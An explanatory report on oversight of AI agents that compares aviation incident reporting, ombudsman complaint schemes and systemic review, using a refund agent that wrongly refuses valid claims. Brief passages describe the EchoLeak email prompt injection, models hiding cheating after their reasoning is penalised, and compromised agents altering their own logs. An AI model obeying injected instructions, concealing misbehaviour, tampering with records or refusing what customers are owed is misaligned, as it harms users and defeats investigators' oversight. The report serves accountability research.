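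Only the third and sixth recommendations closely follow aviation's separation of learning from blame. The seventh may work against it, because GovAI wants someone to make sure developers fix their systems, whereas the NTSB can recommend a change but can't order one. If the body that receives confidential reports also has to make sure problems are fixed, developers may start to treat it as a regulator. None of the seven recommendations deals with compensation.

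A private proposal follows ASRS more closely. In August 2026, members of the industry group Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft plan for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which would confidentially collect reports of AI security incidents and near misses. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as a precedent and says the analysis would be "focused on learning rather than blame". According to Channel Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary report.

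SAFE would leave existing legal duties in place, so it couldn't offer a company anything like a pilot's immunity. Accascina objects that SAFE also has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run the exchange, and governments could join only as "non-controlling observers". Accascina would keep the reports confidential but publish the lessons by default, because otherwise developers outside the group would repeat mistakes its members already understand.

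### What investigators would need from an agent

An independent investigator needs a way to work out why an agent failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. Its framework covers three kinds of cause, which can all contribute to the same failure. The table applies the framework to the refund agent that ignores an extended returns period.

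| Kind of cause | What it covers | A possible cause of the wrong refusals |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code that connects the model to its tools | Training rewarded the agent for low spending on refunds |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available at the time | The tool that looks up the returns policy was unavailable |
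| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent read about the extension but didn't apply it to this purchase |

"Cognitive" describes only the agent's observable behaviour here. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think as people do.

The retailer could repair a faulty lookup tool in an afternoon, but if the model has learned to refuse, the provider might have to retrain it. A customer's complaint isn't enough to determine which fix is needed.

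To tell the causes apart, investigators need three kinds of record:

- activity logs, including the instructions the agent received, the outside information it read, its written reasoning, its actions and the time of each
- documentation of the system, including the exact version and recent changes
- information about each tool, such as what the agent asked it to do, what it returned and any errors

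Ezell and colleagues recommend including only redacted or non-sensitive logs in the incident report, because full logs can contain private data. Companies would keep the full logs for investigators who ask for them.

These logs may not last long enough. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Some approved business customers could arrange for Anthropic or OpenAI to store nothing. If a retailer's customer waits six weeks to question a refund, the provider may already have deleted its copy, although the retailer may have its own.

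The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, shows how little investigators can learn from public information. Researchers found that an email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could only guess whether Copilot had failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or had recognised them and complied anyway. They would have needed the logs and reasoning traces to find out, and to judge whether the fix was adequate.

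An agent's written reasoning is also imperfect evidence, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the action. Ezell and colleagues cite research at OpenAI in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating could lead them to hide the misbehaviour. Training can therefore make an agent's record less reliable, much as the threat of punishment can make a pilot's report less candid.

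Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, extend the list of records to attacks on agents. Two editors combined contributions from 23 experts in universities and industry, each writing within their own specialty. The result is a collection of expert judgements, not a survey, and the contributors didn't necessarily endorse every part. They recommend that a report on a compromised agent also record:

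- what the agent read from and wrote to its memory, in case an attacker planted something there
- how much autonomy the designers intended it to have, and how much it had during the incident
- who delegated the task, and whose identity and permissions the agent used for each action
- what it exchanged with other agents, since a failure can arise from their interaction even if each one works as intended

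An attacker can plant instructions in an agent's memory a little at a time, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices the attack. The experts also identified risks that aviation investigators rarely face. A compromised agent could alter its own logs, and an attacker who knows the reporting rules could design an attack that won't show up in a report. Someone could also attack a company to make it disclose its secrets in the incident report. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want tamper-resistant records, but they consider how best to produce them an open research question.

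Nobody has settled what incident reports are for. A report that helps engineers reproduce a failure needs different evidence from one that has to stand up in court. Investigators and claimants would still want many of the same logs, so putting them in separate institutions doesn't determine who gets access.

### Agents that frontier reporting would miss

GovAI's recommendations focus on frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that this focus leaves out many of the agents people use. Their memo responds to New York's RAISE Act, which identifies frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them.

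Training cost is a poor guide to what an agent can do. A model that was cheap to train but has access to a company's bank account may be riskier than an expensive one that only answers questions. Matias and Zhang would instead look at how autonomously an agent works, where it operates and which tools it has.

Open models create a second problem. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run the model on their own computers, and the developer can't see what it does. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If the retailer built its refund agent on an open model, the model's developer couldn't report the wrong refusals because it wouldn't know about them.

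Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, including the companies that deploy agents. They also want lower reporting costs and strong rules on conflicts of interest, because they think the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

This objection concerns who reports, so it doesn't undermine the case for separating investigation from blame. But it makes the aviation model harder to copy, since ASRS serves one industry and agents work in almost every industry. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) offers a partial answer in FLARE-AI, an open-source system that lets anyone report a flaw in any general-purpose AI system. It is designed to send each report to everyone who needs it, but at its launch in July 2026 it was a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations.

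### Where the comparison with aviation breaks down

Pilots are exposed to the dangers they report. Accascina, who might fly through the same airspace next week, argues that people disclose problems voluntarily only when they expect this to make things safer, "including for themselves". A retailer can instead gain from the problem it would report. When its agent refuses 1,000 valid claims worth $80,000 in total, the retailer keeps money it owes its customers.

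A safe harbour may be too weak to overcome that incentive. Suppose a regulator has a 5% chance each month of discovering the wrong refusals and fining the retailer $500,000. Silence then costs the retailer an average of $25,000 a month in fines and saves it $80,000. If the retailer reports the fault, a safe harbour spares it the fine, but it has to correct the agent and give up the $80,000. Leaving aside its reputation, the retailer does better by saying nothing unless the monthly chance of discovery is above 16%.

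Incidents are much more likely to be discovered in aviation than in AI. Replying to Accascina, a reader, Justin Philip Flores, pointed out that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place whether or not the pilot reports it, whereas the public often learns about an AI incident only when the company chooses to disclose it. Immunity is valuable to a pilot because the FAA may well find out anyway. Flores also doubted that lawmakers would offer AI companies a similar deal after the summer's incidents.

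The comparison works better when a failure harms the company itself. If an agent deletes its owner's code, the owner has good reason to want an investigation. Companies also sometimes disclose failures that embarrass them. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment and revealed six more incidents (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*). But a company that chooses which failures to reveal can leave out the ones that matter most.

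ASRS also differs in protecting individuals, while a safe harbour for AI would mostly protect companies. The closest equivalent of a pilot may be an engineer who notices the fault in the logs. Engineers generally have no licence for a regulator to suspend, so they have more to fear from their employer and would need protection against dismissal. Wei and Heim note that the FAA runs some of its other reporting programmes with labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. They also expect competition between AI developers to discourage sharing.

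These differences weaken the case for purely voluntary reporting more than the case for independent investigators. LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, supports mandatory reporting of serious incidents partly because companies might otherwise be reluctant to disclose them. A duty to report doesn't have to lead to punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues point to EU aviation rules, which combine mandatory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and a just culture.

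There is some evidence that even reporting to an enforcer can improve safety. Wei and Heim cite a study by Kesari, which found that laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly by deterring unsafe practices. But when the US road safety regulator's reporting requirements were vague, car makers denied defects and gave misleading answers. Advocates of separation expect such evasion, though clearer requirements might also have reduced it. Their argument also depends on how much the fear of lawsuits keeps companies from disclosing problems.

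Aviation investigators can avoid assigning blame partly because victims have another route to compensation. Under the Montreal Convention, an airline is liable for a passenger's death or injury in an accident on an international flight up to a fixed limit, even if it wasn't at fault. The family doesn't need the investigators' conclusions to claim that money. If someone else's AI travel agent cancels a passenger's trip, the passenger has no comparable guarantee and would probably need the agent's logs to prove the claim. If the investigator has promised to keep those logs confidential, the passenger may have no other way to get them.

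## The case for using complaints as part of oversight

Aviation's reporting system relies mainly on reports from the people who made a mistake. Other scholars would start with the people harmed by it, because they know things that no supervisor can find in a log. When the refund agent refuses a claim, its log records the request, the returns policy it looked up and the refusal. The customer may also know that a shop assistant promised her an extra month to return the item. On this view, a complaint is both a request for redress and evidence about the system, and that evidence is wasted if complaints staff never share it with a supervisor.

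### Police patrols and fire alarms

The best-known version of this argument comes from political science. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to oversee federal agencies. In a "police patrol", Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative, to find and discourage violations. In a "fire alarm" system, Congress sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from what Congress wanted, and seek a remedy from the agency, a court or Congress itself.

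The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) gives annual budget hearings as an example of police patrol oversight. Its fire alarm example is from 2014, when news outlets and an inspector general reported long waits at veterans' health facilities and the deaths of veterans on the waiting lists. Congress then investigated and passed a law.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols, whose rarity political scientists had often taken as a sign that Congress neglected oversight. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time on decisions that harmed nobody, which earns them no credit with voters. They examine only a sample, so they miss violations that an injured group would have reported. And when citizens, interest groups and courts do the monitoring, they also bear most of the cost.

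The refund agent shows how much time alarms can save. One in 200 of its decisions is a wrong refusal, so a supervisor who reviewed decisions at random would have to read about 6,000 to find 30 wrong ones. The complaints desk found 30 by reading just 30 complaints. Even if another 270 customers had complained about correct refusals, one complaint in ten would still have revealed an error, which is 20 times the rate in the random sample. The supervisor could find errors faster by sampling only refusals, but would still have to work out what each customer was entitled to.

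The argument about cost is less convincing for AI agents. A trade association can afford to watch a federal agency, but a customer who has lost $80 may not think a complaint is worth an afternoon. Leaving the monitoring to her saves the supervisor money, but it may mean that nobody does it.

Complaints can also mislead. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability*, point out that a legislator can learn about an agency through direct monitoring, the agency's own reports or an informed third party. Monitoring takes time, the agency may not want to reveal what it knows, and the third party may have reasons to misrepresent what happened. A supervisor of the refund agent has the same three options. The retailer holds the logs but profits from the wrong refusals, while a customer may lie to get a refund she isn't owed. Since anyone who communicates can lie, Lupia and McCubbins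 would design institutions around people's motives for lying.

Even honest complaints are one-sided. Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, discuss Prendergast's research on agencies that provide benefits. Clients complain when an agency refuses them a benefit but not when it grants one by mistake, much as students dispute only the grades that seem too low. A supervisor who judged the refund agent by complaints alone would never hear about refunds paid by mistake, and the retailer could get a perfect record by paying every claim. Cameron and Gordon also warn that an overseer may stop listening to someone who raises the alarm too often.

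In one model of elections, a challenger's warnings about an incumbent are useful only if voters can check them with almost no effort. By that standard, a complaint with a receipt attached is very useful. A complaint that an AI hiring agent discriminates against mothers is harder to use, because most of the evidence needed to check it is in other people's applications.

### How an ombudsman works

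Ombudsmen have long experience of checking complaints that the complainant can't prove alone. If the retailer belonged to an ombudsman scheme, a refused customer would typically go through these steps:

1. She complains to the retailer, which gets a chance to put things right.
2. If the retailer rejects the complaint or doesn't answer, she takes it to the ombudsman, who checks that the scheme covers it. She doesn't need a lawyer.
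3. An investigator hears both sides and asks the retailer for its records, including the agent's log.
4. The investigator may suggest a settlement, which ends the case if both sides agree.
5. Otherwise, the ombudsman decides whether the retailer treated her fairly and recommends a remedy, such as a refund, an apology or a change to the agent.
6. The retailer decides whether to comply. If it refuses, the ombudsman can usually publish the refusal.

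Some ombudsmen have more power at the last step. For example, a decision by the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service binds the firm if the customer accepts it.

The third step matters most for AI agents. A court would usually expect the customer to work out which records she needs and ask for them, whereas an ombudsman's investigator can do this for her. The investigator still has to understand the records, so an ombudsman who handles complaints about agents needs to employ technical staff or have access to some.

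The remedies in the fifth step include redress for one person and changes that protect everyone else. Carol Harlow and Richard Rawlings, two British scholars of administrative law, call these roles "fire-fighting" and "fire-watching". The ombudsman fights the fire by settling the grievance and getting the customer her $80, and watches for others by looking for the fault that led 30 customers of the same retailer to make the same complaint. An ombudsman who does both can recommend that the retailer correct the agent, search its old logs and pay the 970 customers who never complained.

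An American case about simpler software followed this path, though the complaint went to a regulator. The tutoring company iTutorGroup used software that automatically rejected older applicants. Each rejection would have looked unremarkable on its own, but one applicant became suspicious and applied again with a more recent birth date, which got her an interview. Her complaint led the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, to a pattern that covered more than 200 qualified applicants. The company settled in 2023 and agreed to pay $365,000 to the people it had rejected.

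### What own-initiative powers add

An ombudsman who can act only on complaints depends on applicants like her. With own-initiative powers, an ombudsman can open an investigation when a newspaper, a researcher or a company reports a possible problem, even if nobody affected knows about it. The ombudsman can also choose the scope of the investigation. The retailer's 30 complaints would justify an inquiry into all its refusals that month, or into other shops that bought the same agent.

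A Finnish case shows why oversight can matter to people who would never have complained. In 2020, Finland's National Bureau of Investigation used Clearview AI's facial recognition software to identify possible victims of child sexual abuse, without adequate privacy safeguards. The people in the photographs had no obvious way to find out. The police reported the breach in 2021, and the country's data protection ombudsman ordered them to inform the victims and called for Clearview to erase the data it held. Unlike many ombudsmen, this one is a regulator with binding powers.

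Own-initiative investigations are a form of police patrol, so they bring back the problem of deciding where to look. Complaints can help with that decision. An ombudsman who has read 30 complaints about extended returns periods knows what to search for in the logs of a retailer that has received none.

### Why individual rights and systemic regulation may need each other

Kaminski (2019), in *Binary Governance*, gives a reason to want both complaints and supervision even if supervisors could find every error by themselves. She identifies three kinds of concern about decisions by algorithms and argues that no single approach to regulation can address all of them. Each could arise when the hiring agent rejects an applicant:

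- A dignitary concern is about respect for a person's dignity and autonomy. The applicant may object that software made a decision about her career and nobody would listen to her, even if the decision was correct.
- A justificatory concern is about whether the reasons for a decision are legitimate. If the agent marks people down for living far from the office, distance may well predict who resigns, but the applicant can still dispute whether an employer should use it.
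- An instrumental concern is about bad results, such as errors and bias. Misreading dates is one example.

Kaminski argues that only individual rights can fully address the dignitary and justificatory concerns. An audit may show that the hiring agent makes few errors, but it doesn't give the applicant a hearing or a reason. Systemic regulation is better suited to the instrumental concern, because one applicant's hearing doesn't reveal how often the agent is wrong. She therefore proposes combining individual due process rights with "collaborative governance", in which regulators and companies jointly regulate the system as a whole.

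The two parts can help each other. If an explanation reveals the misread dates, the applicant can use it to challenge the rejection, and a regulator can use it to check other applications for the same error. But Kaminski expects them to be in tension at other times. One likely source is the loss of candour that aviation tries to avoid.

Collaboration between regulators and companies is risky because outsiders can't easily tell whether the regulator is too lenient. Kaminski argues that such arrangements will fail without some accountability to the public and to the people affected. Where that accountability is missing, individual rights can help make the arrangement legitimate. Her main example is the GDPR, which gives individuals rights over automated decisions and also relies heavily on collaborative governance.

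Her argument supports having both oversight and redress, but it doesn't require a single institution to provide them. An equality body could hear the applicant's case while a market surveillance authority audits the agent, as long as each shares what it learns with the other.

### Incident reports without remedies

Incident reporting has a similar gap if nobody connects it to redress. Unless someone has a duty to act on the reports, they neither compensate the people already harmed nor prevent the next failure. Supporters of redress therefore want each report to lead to a way for the people affected to contest a decision, correct an error or claim compensation.

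People with a complaint about an AI system can face obstacles at every stage. They first have to discover that an AI system was involved. Pittsburgh, for example, used a predictive policing algorithm from February 2017, but the public learned of it only in October 2018, from a paper by university researchers. They then have to find the right body to complain to, which is hard when one agent's mistake could concern a consumer regulator, a data protection authority and an equality body. Next they need evidence. Teachers in Houston couldn't check their algorithmic scores because the developer treated the method as a trade secret, and they had to sue their schools. Finally, they have to judge whether the answer they receive is fair and whether to appeal.

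If the person harmed received a copy of the incident report, she would learn that a system had failed and who was responsible for it, which could shorten this process considerably. Article 73 of the EU AI Act doesn't entitle her to a copy. An ombudsman could help her choose a route and obtain the evidence, but if she didn't know that anything had gone wrong, only an own-initiative investigation or a duty to notify her would help.

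This argument conflicts with the aviation model, which separates reports from compensation claims. A possible compromise is to tell people that an incident affected them and what happened, but keep the investigators' opinions out of court.

### A regulator that uses complaints to decide whom to inspect

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises banks and other lenders in the United States, has tried this combination on a large scale. The Bureau normally forwards a consumer's complaint to the company for a response and doesn't decide who is right, so this is weaker redress than an ombudsman's decision. But Littwin (2016) describes handling complaints as one of the Bureau's core functions and notes that complaints also inform its supervision, examinations and new rules. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Intake Form*, a filing about its complaint form, likewise links complaint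 data to supervision, enforcement and market monitoring.

The Bureau can't examine every lender, so it has to decide where to send its examiners. HousingWire's *CFPB analyst we use consumer complaint database as insider guide for exams* reports that, according to a member of the supervision staff, the Bureau considers the number and content of complaints and weights them by possible violations of law. Under such a system, a few complaints about illegal fees could count for more than many about slow service. Complaints are only one part of a wider risk assessment that lets the Bureau compare products across banks and other lenders, according to MortgageOrb's *CFPB*.

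Lenders have objected to the way the Bureau publishes and counts complaints. MortgageOrb reports that most think the public database does more harm than good, mainly because it could damage their reputations, although many use it to improve their operations. At the request of the Mortgage Bankers Association, the Bureau separated complaints about issuing loans from complaints about managing them, and disclosed how it adjusts the raw numbers. A regulator of AI agents would need to adjust its numbers in a similar way, because a retailer whose agent handles 200,000 requests a month will probably attract more complaints than one whose agent handles 2,000, even if it makes fewer mistakes per request.

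Of 17 staff interviewed in the Bureau's supervision, enforcement and fair lending division, 16 relied on complaint data in their work and 14 used it for supervision. Seven said that it helped to determine which companies the Bureau examined and when. Only two used it to support legal actions. The interviewers chose people who already used the data, so the figure of 16 is unsurprising. The interviews also do not show whether examinations prompted by complaints find more violations or recover more money for consumers than other examinations.

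Like the Bureau, the Federal Reserve System supervises banks and uses complaint data to decide what its examinations should cover, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *A Note from the Editors*. The Fed can start a targeted examination if complaints suggest systemic violations that cause significant harm. This is close to what Harlow and Rawlings mean by fire-watching, but with a supervisor's power to inspect.

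The Bureau's recent history shows how much the method depends on the institution that runs it. In June 2026, a federal appeals court blocked the Trump administration's attempt to fire nearly two-thirds of the Bureau's staff (Berry, *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*, 2026). In July, a judge approved an agreement between the Bureau and its union that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). On 1 December, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a report on significant changes to the Bureau's priorities and workforce.

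The public can also see less of the Bureau's work. The Bureau removed from its website supervisory reports and more than a decade of consumer guidance and other records, according to Berry's *In ongoing records purge, CFPB deletes supervisory reports* (2026). It will also stop publishing consumers' own accounts of their complaints, according to Law360's *CFPB Will No Longer Post Narratives In Complaint Database*. Consumer advocates warn that this will make patterns of misconduct harder to see. The Bureau's examiners could still read the accounts, but outsiders would find it harder to notice if the examiners stopped acting on them.

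### Proposals for an AI ombudsman

Several proposals would create a complaints body specifically for AI. In 2022, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity called for an independent ombudsman to investigate and resolve complaints. Route Fifty's *Make AI accountable by adding redress tools, researchers say* reports that the ombudsman would also keep a public record of AI incidents, so that regulators could follow trends and developers could learn from one another's mistakes. People harmed by an AI system could complain to the agency that oversees it or go to court.

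The Berkeley researchers also wanted consumer groups and research institutions to be able to bring cases. They argued that such organisations had discovered most of the harmful or biased AI systems exposed in recent years. A consumer group can collect hundreds of rejections and look for a pattern, which would help with complaints that no single applicant can prove.

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, recommended an AI ombudsman for the UK. The ombudsman would help people resolve complaints, direct them to the right regulator, and tell the government what kinds of harm people experience and whether they obtain redress. The UK could create a new specialist body or train the staff of existing ombudsmen. Existing ombudsmen know their own industries, which helps when a dispute is mainly about an insurance policy, for example, rather than the AI. A specialist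 body would be more likely to notice that complaints about an insurer, a shop and an airline all involve the same model.

New York City has gone further with its own AI systems. The New York City Council's *City Council establishes new AI oversight office other AI initiatives* (2025) announced the GUARD Act, a package of laws that creates an Office of Algorithmic Data Accountability and sets minimum standards for the city's AI. The office will audit AI systems before and after city agencies deploy them, and must investigate complaints from the public, according to CDO Magazine (2025). It can therefore find problems through both audits and complaints, but it has no authority over a private retailer's refund agent.

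*NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026), a bill before the New York City Council that Council Member Julie Won sponsored in May, would cover private companies. It would create an office of AI oversight within the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection. The office would run an online portal and have to review and respond to complaints that someone's use of AI broke the consumer laws the department enforces. It could then recommend enforcement, refer the complaint to another agency, warn consumers or propose new rules.

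| Proposal | What the body could do with a complaint | How it would contribute to oversight | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley ombudsman | Investigate and resolve it | A public record of incidents | Proposed in 2022 |
| Ada Lovelace Institute ombudsman | Help resolve it or direct the person to a regulator | Information for government on harms and redress | Proposed in 2023 |
| New York City GUARD Act office | Investigate it | Audits of the city's own AI systems | Passed in November 2025 |
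| New York City Introduction 919 office | Respond, refer it or recommend enforcement | Consumer warnings and proposed rules | In committee |

A customer who was refused a refund would get an answer from the Introduction 919 office, but the office couldn't impose fines or order the retailer to pay her $80 or change the agent. Its influence would depend on whether the department and the city's lawyers followed its recommendations.

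The department's experience with an earlier law suggests that opening a complaints portal isn't enough. Since July 2023, it has enforced a rule requiring employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. In December 2025, state auditors reported that the department had received only two complaints about such tools in the period they reviewed. The auditors' own review of a group of companies found at least 17 potential violations, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026).

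The auditors recommended directing complaints to the right people, getting more technical help, and looking for violations without waiting for someone to complain. Introduction 919 mainly addresses the first recommendation. Its official summary mentions no power for the office to inspect a company that nobody has complained about.

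## The case for reviewing systems rather than individual cases

New York's state auditors examined companies directly and found far more potential violations of the hiring rule than complaints had revealed. Some scholars would expect any process that waits for complaints to miss violations in this way. They argue that deciding cases one at a time can't govern a system that makes millions of decisions, so reviewers should examine how the whole system works.

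The argument comes mainly from research on content moderation, in which platforms such as Facebook decide which posts to remove, label or show to fewer people. Software already makes most of these decisions, and users can appeal many of them, so the field has several years of experience with both kinds of review.

### Douek's argument

The best-known version is by the legal scholar Evelyn Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*. Douek objects to a "standard picture" in which a platform writes rules like a legislature, moderators apply them to posts like judges, and unhappy users appeal to a higher court. The argument against this picture has five steps:

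1. Software makes most moderation decisions, often without judging what a post says. Facebook removed 933 million pieces of content in 2021, according to Pluralistic's *A systemic (not individual) approach to content moderation* (2022), Cory Doctorow's summary of a draft of the article. Platforms also remove groups of accounts for acting together, which nobody could detect from a single post.
2. Mistakes are certain at this scale, so a platform can only choose which kind it prefers. Early in the pandemic, Facebook enforced a ban on mask adverts and blocked volunteer mask makers by mistake. A looser filter would have spared the volunteers but let through more adverts, possibly including some for counterfeit masks.
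3. The most important choices come before any individual case. They include how sensitive the filters are, which fact-checkers the platform trusts and how widely it spreads each post. An appeal rarely reaches these choices.
4. The people who appeal aren't representative. In one quarter, Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals from Facebook and Instagram users, received 20 times as many from people whose own posts Meta had removed as from people who wanted someone else's post removed. As Douek told Justin Hendrix in *The Sunday Show* (2022), there is no reason to think Facebook is 20 times less accurate at removing posts than at leaving them up.
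5. Correcting one decision leaves its cause in place. More procedure for each user can also slow down decisions for everyone else.

Douek concludes that giving users ever more rights to be told of decisions, be given reasons and appeal produces "accountability theatre", which looks like accountability but leaves a platform's main choices unexamined.

The second step is the hardest to dispute. *Masnick's Impossibility Theorem*, published by Techdirt, illustrates it with a platform that gets 99.9% of its decisions right and still makes 350,000 mistakes a day. The refund agent is right 99.5% of the time and still refuses 1,000 valid claims a month. The retailer could set the agent to approve more claims, but would then pay more invalid ones. One customer's complaint can't show whether the retailer has balanced these two kinds of error fairly.

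The fifth step is weaker, because reviewing a single case sometimes reveals the cause. One complaint led to the iTutorGroup settlement, which covered more than 200 applicants. Douek accepts that an individual error can be an early warning, but doesn't think correcting such errors makes a platform accountable overall.

Douek would instead require platforms to publish annual plans that explain how they will enforce their rules and guard against errors. Platforms would also have to disclose where their errors cluster and separate the staff who enforce the rules from those responsible for growth and lobbying. Complaints would still have a role, partly through "aggregated claims", in which a reviewer examines every adverse decision of one type over a certain period. For the retailer, that could mean reviewing every refusal last month that involved the extended returns period, whether or not the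 customer complained.

### The published reply

Kate Klonick, a law professor who had interviewed current and former platform employees about moderation, replied to Douek in the *Harvard Law Review Forum* with *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She agrees that individual decisions are a poor way to signal problems to the system, and that they often come too late and offer users too little. But she denies that anyone held the standard picture, which Douek attributes to eight academic works. She quotes several of those works describing automated systems, trade-offs and outside influence. Her own 2018 article had already said that software handled "the vast majority" of moderation.

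For AI agents, the question of who said this first matters less than Klonick's other objections. She argues that Douek presents a false choice, because individual decisions are part of the system and understanding the system requires understanding them too. She also points out that Douek wrote in 2020 that the Oversight Board could bring scrutiny to decisions that platforms made in private.

Klonick argues that plans, audits and compliance reports can become theatre too. She cites Ethan Bernstein's finding that closer observation can lead factory workers to hide what they do. Ari Waldman gives a similar warning about compliance programmes in his favourable Jotwell review of Douek's draft.

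The refund agent shows how easily this could happen. If the retailer counts a refusal as a mistake only when a customer successfully disputes it, the retailer will find 30 mistakes in 200,000 decisions and report an error rate of 0.015%. The true rate is 0.5%, more than 30 times as high. An annual plan wouldn't expose the difference unless somebody outside the retailer checked a sample of the decisions.

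Klonick's last objection is to putting a government agency in charge of the "quality" of moderation, a standard that Douek admits is contested. Klonick fears the agency could use such a vague standard to control what people say. This problem is serious for speech but much smaller for refunds, because an agency that checks whether a retailer follows its own returns policy isn't deciding what anyone may publish.

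### Justifying a system to the public

Gillis and Simons (2019) reach a similar conclusion in *Explanation < Justification* by asking what it means for an institution to be accountable. They answer that it must justify its conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. An explanation is useful only if it contributes to that.

They illustrate the difference with a driver who is paralysed after a wheel comes off his car. An investigator gives him a report about centrifugal force and the molecular structure of the polymers on the car's left side. The report may be accurate, but he wants to know why the wheel came off when Ford had serviced the car a month earlier. In a second example, Facebook gives users a tool that shows how their feed would change under different conditions, such as living in another state or having fewer photos of cats. A user could learn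 a lot about her feed without finding out why Facebook ranks posts by engagement.

For the refund agent, an explanation might be that the customer returned her purchase after 34 days and the agent applied a 30-day limit. A justification would have to cover why the retailer rewarded the agent for low spending on refunds and how the retailer checked for wrongful refusals. Gillis and Simons want institutions to give such justifications mainly to regulators and other public bodies with the information and power to act on them. They doubt that individuals acting alone can do much with explanations, since people often struggle to understand even simple disclosures.

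Their own example of the paralysed driver complicates this, because he is an individual who wants a justification from Ford. A regulator could judge Ford's servicing better than he could, but he would be just as entitled to an answer. The example is a good argument against useless explanations, but a weaker one for giving useful ones to someone else.

### The Article 20 proposal

Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, already requires platforms to let users contest individual moderation decisions. Platforms must reverse a decision if the complaint shows that it was unjustified. They must decide complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and can't rely solely on automation.

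Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires human supervision of how complaints are handled. Griffin and Stallman (2024) argue in *A Systemic Approach to Implementing the DSA’s Human-in-the-Loop Requirement* (Verfassungsblog) that staff need only supervise the complaints system as a whole, although the more obvious reading is that a person has to recheck every contested decision. They rely partly on the law's preamble, which says that complaint-handling "systems" must be subject to human review. Their reading is plausible but uncertain, because Article 20 itself refers to the supervision of "decisions".

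They also have practical reasons. In three months, YouTube removed 9 million videos and 1.16 billion comments. Moderators who work to demanding quotas tend to defer to the software they are supposed to check, a habit known as automation bias, so giving them more complaints may just produce more rubber-stamping. Under the proposal, human review would work like this:

1. Policy experts examine a statistically representative sample of the system's decisions.
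2. The system shows them what triggered each decision.
3. The experts look for patterns in the errors. They might find, for example, that the system confuses news reports about terrorism with recruitment propaganda.
4. Their feedback improves the system's later decisions.

Griffin and Stallman make an exception for people who lose their entire account. These users should generally be able to discuss the decision with a person, who should also make sure the system learns from any mistake.

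The retailer could follow the same method by checking 2,000 random decisions a month. It would find about 10 wrong refusals, enough to estimate the error rate at between 0.2% and 0.9%. The 30 complaints can't provide such an estimate, because nobody knows how many wrongly refused customers didn't complain. But reviewing complaints turns up individual errors with much less reading, so the retailer has good reason to use both methods.

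The proposal is less reassuring for a customer whose complaint goes to a second automated system. If both systems ignore the extended returns period, her complaint will fail for the same reason as her original request. The experts may later find the fault in their sample and correct it, but the proposal doesn't include revisiting complaints the system has already rejected.

### Boards that decide cases

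Meta's Oversight Board is the most prominent attempt to govern a large automated system through selected cases. Users can appeal to the Board once they have exhausted Meta's own process, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which to hear. Its rulings on individual cases bind Meta unless following them could break the law, according to its website, *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world*. The Board also makes non-binding recommendations about Meta's rules, and Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

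In 2024 the Board received 558,235 appeals and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025), or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. As a source of individual redress, this is negligible. The Board has more influence through its recommendations, and it says that Meta has implemented, is working on or already does 74% of what it has recommended since 2021. The detailed figures are less impressive:

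| Status in August 2025 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done this or already did, but published no proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

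Some of the adopted recommendations affected many people. A case about an altered video of President Biden led Meta to label AI-generated content. Another recommendation lets users avoid a penalty for a first minor violation by completing a short educational exercise, and nearly 3 million Facebook and Instagram users started it within three months. Individual rulings could not plausibly have reached as many people. The Board therefore does much of its useful work by reviewing systems, but it draws its questions from individual cases, which supports Klonick's point that reviewing systems and reviewing cases can't be neatly separated.

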